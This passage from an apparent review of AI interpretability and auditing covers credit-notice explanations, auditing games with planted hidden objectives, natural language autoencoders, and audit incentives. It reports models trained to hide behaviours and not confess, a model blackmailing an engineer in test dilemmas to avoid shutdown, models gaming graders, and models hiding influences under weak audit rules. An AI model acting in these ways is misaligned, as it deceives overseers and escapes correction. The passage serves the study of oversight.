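| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the credit use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

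Ranking factors by the last column can also fail. Suppose the 4-point penalty applied if either of two factors was bad, and both were bad for this applicant. Improving only one would leave the full penalty in place, so each factor would score 0 and the lender might leave both off the notice. Averaging over orders would give each factor 2 points. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not choose between the methods, but they say that a lender who uses the averages should explain how they serve the notice's purposes.

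A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold. One example in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The Wells Fargo method permits such a reference, but its published illustration uses someone at a favorable 75th percentile on every factor. A notice based on that reference could list a factor on which the applicant was already good enough to be approved.

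If the intended use determines which test counts, developers can describe that use in a way that favors a test they expect to pass. To address this, Shanklin and colleagues propose that developers publish their choices and the reasons for them. Critics could then object to a particular choice, such as the 75th-percentile profile, instead of arguing about whether the explanation is "faithful" in general.

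This works reasonably well for credit notices because the law has stated purposes and its official interpretation gives examples. Other uses have less guidance, and an overseer has nothing comparable for deciding which altered inputs would reveal a hidden goal. The analysis is also limited to feature rankings and lists of features, and to tests that alter a fixed model's inputs. But the central point applies more widely. A tester has to know whether a claim is about a network's outputs or the steps that produce them, as with the formula for the |x| network.

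### Whether better explanations help auditors

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps people find problems. In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behavior in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which three of four teams of researchers found the planted objective.

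Earlier researchers had made such games repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a larger and more varied set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

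With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it needed no access to the target's activations. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. On the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

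Some tools produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in this model, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The same tool was more helpful on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, where it raised the agent's success from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though two of the tools that needed no activations reached 15 in 16.

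AuditBench compares tools, but it doesn't show whether a more faithful explanation is more useful. Testing this requires explanations of the same kind with different faithfulness scores. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) come closest to providing these. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. A better reconstruction gives the description a higher score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls this score the main criterion NLA users apply.

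Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked both the reconstruction score and the usefulness of the descriptions during training. They trained 12 NLAs on activations from Qwen3-8B. In the first 100 training steps, the descriptions improved on every task. Over the next 400, the reconstruction score kept rising but the other results diverged:

- The descriptions got better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say.
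- They got worse at revealing when a book was written, and at revealing how the model solved a math problem in its head.
- They did not improve at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an NLA can raise its score by including details that help with reconstruction but not with auditing. In an extreme case, it could just repeat the model's input text.

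Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that the score cannot guarantee a useful description. Suppose an NLA writes "dog" when it should write "cat" and "cat" when it should write "dog", and the second model swaps the words back before reconstructing the activation. The score stays the same, but anyone who reads the description learns something false.

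Denamganaï then tested whether a language model could use the descriptions to pick a true account of a conversation from similar false ones. Its gain was 12% on Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% on Gemma-3-12B, where 0% is no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. When it read the conversation itself, the gain was 92% to 100%. Overseers usually have the conversation, so a fairer test is whether the descriptions reveal something that it doesn't. Denamganaï tried this by checking whether readers could tell from the descriptions if a hint had caused the model's answer. They learned little about this from the descriptions, although a simple classifier could detect it from the activations.

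Some results from actual use are more encouraging. Bazzani and Mossing report that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs led researchers to cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how a grader would judge it, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. Anthropic also tried NLAs in an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation led it to put chocolate in every recipe. Karvonen and colleagues write that NLAs and two other tools that read activations had helped in such games, but none of the three helped in their own study of naturally occurring behavior. They replicated this result with predictors from three companies, and even had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools.

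Planted behaviors may be easier to find because narrow training leaves obvious traces in activations. Finding a suspicious topic in a model is also easier than predicting which change to a prompt will alter its behavior. The tools may therefore be useful for deciding what to investigate, even if they don't explain why a behavior occurs.

None of these studies gave investigators better- and worse-scoring explanations and measured how often the investigators found a planted behavior. Bazzani and Mossing come closest, but they used fixed questions and a language model as judge instead of an open-ended investigation. The studies also didn't test circuits, transcoders or parameter decompositions. We therefore don't know whether explanations that score higher on the tests in the earlier sections would make audits more successful.

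### Training on the test

A score can also lose its value when developers train on it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehavior on the test only from 22% to 15%. Misbehavior fell to about 3% when the training examples included good ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with more of these examples.

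But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making the model much safer in general. They got a better result by training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens of this training worked as well on the original test as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the resulting model did best in a broader assessment.

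This experiment was about a model's behavior, but explanations can have the same problem. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded NLAs for true statements and penalized false ones throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which made them less likely to be false but also less useful. They solved the problem by using the reward only for the last 50 steps, which made the descriptions more accurate without much harm elsewhere. As a similar precaution, Bushnaq and colleagues did not train VPD on one of the scores they used to evaluate it. An overseer should therefore ask which tests the developer trained on, and keep at least one that the developer has not seen.

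The rule for choosing what to check can also create bad incentives. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of its input influenced its answer. An auditor checks a rating by changing that part several times and measuring the share of changes that alter the answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that share.

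If the true influence is 0.5 and the auditor makes three changes, even an honest rating of 0.5 gets an average penalty of 0.083, because three changes give only a rough estimate. If the auditor mostly checks parts that the model rates as important, the model can avoid the penalty by rating everything 0. Giving the model a bonus for each part it reports as important rewards it for overrating parts instead. With a bonus of 0.25, rating an irrelevant part at 0.3 scores 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16 whenever the auditor checks it.

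The solution is to give every part some chance of being checked, whatever its rating. A false rating of 0 then has an average penalty of 0.333 per check, compared with 0.083 for the honest rating. When Zhang and colleagues explained the payoffs to five commercial language models, the models switched almost completely between hiding influences and reporting them honestly, depending on the audit rule. This shows that models can respond to such incentives when told about them, but not that they do so in ordinary use. The advice is sound either way, and it also applies to companies, because an auditor who checks only the risks that a developer reports gives the developer a reason to report fewer.

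### Access and cost

Outside auditors can't run many of these tests. Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights private, so an auditor who can only send prompts can't measure weight distance, intervene on activations or decompose the weights. The auditor could ask the company to run chosen interventions, but would then have to trust the reported results. The auditor can compare outputs without the company's help, but every altered input costs money, which is why Zhang and colleagues assume that an auditor can check only some of a model's stated reasons.

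Even with access to the weights, an auditor may not have an NLA trained on the model being audited. An NLA learns to describe one particular model, but *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that auditors are more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy, and that training a new NLA for each copy would take more resources than the audit. The study therefore applied existing NLAs to 12 fine-tuned models that were hiding a secret word. The descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. That is often enough to find a recurring word, but it might not be enough to find a behavior that appears only briefly.

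Describing every position in a long transcript also takes too much computation. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighboring positions and describing the average. Averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the clues were concentrated at the start of the model's reply. It made invented facts easier to find, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invention. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't tell in advance which length will work best.

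Explanations built from weights require the most resources. The largest model that Bushnaq and colleagues have fully decomposed has 67 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the Llama model in AuditBench. Targeted decomposition requires fewer resources, but someone has to choose the target data, so it is better suited to checking a known behavior or planning an edit than to finding a goal that nobody suspects.
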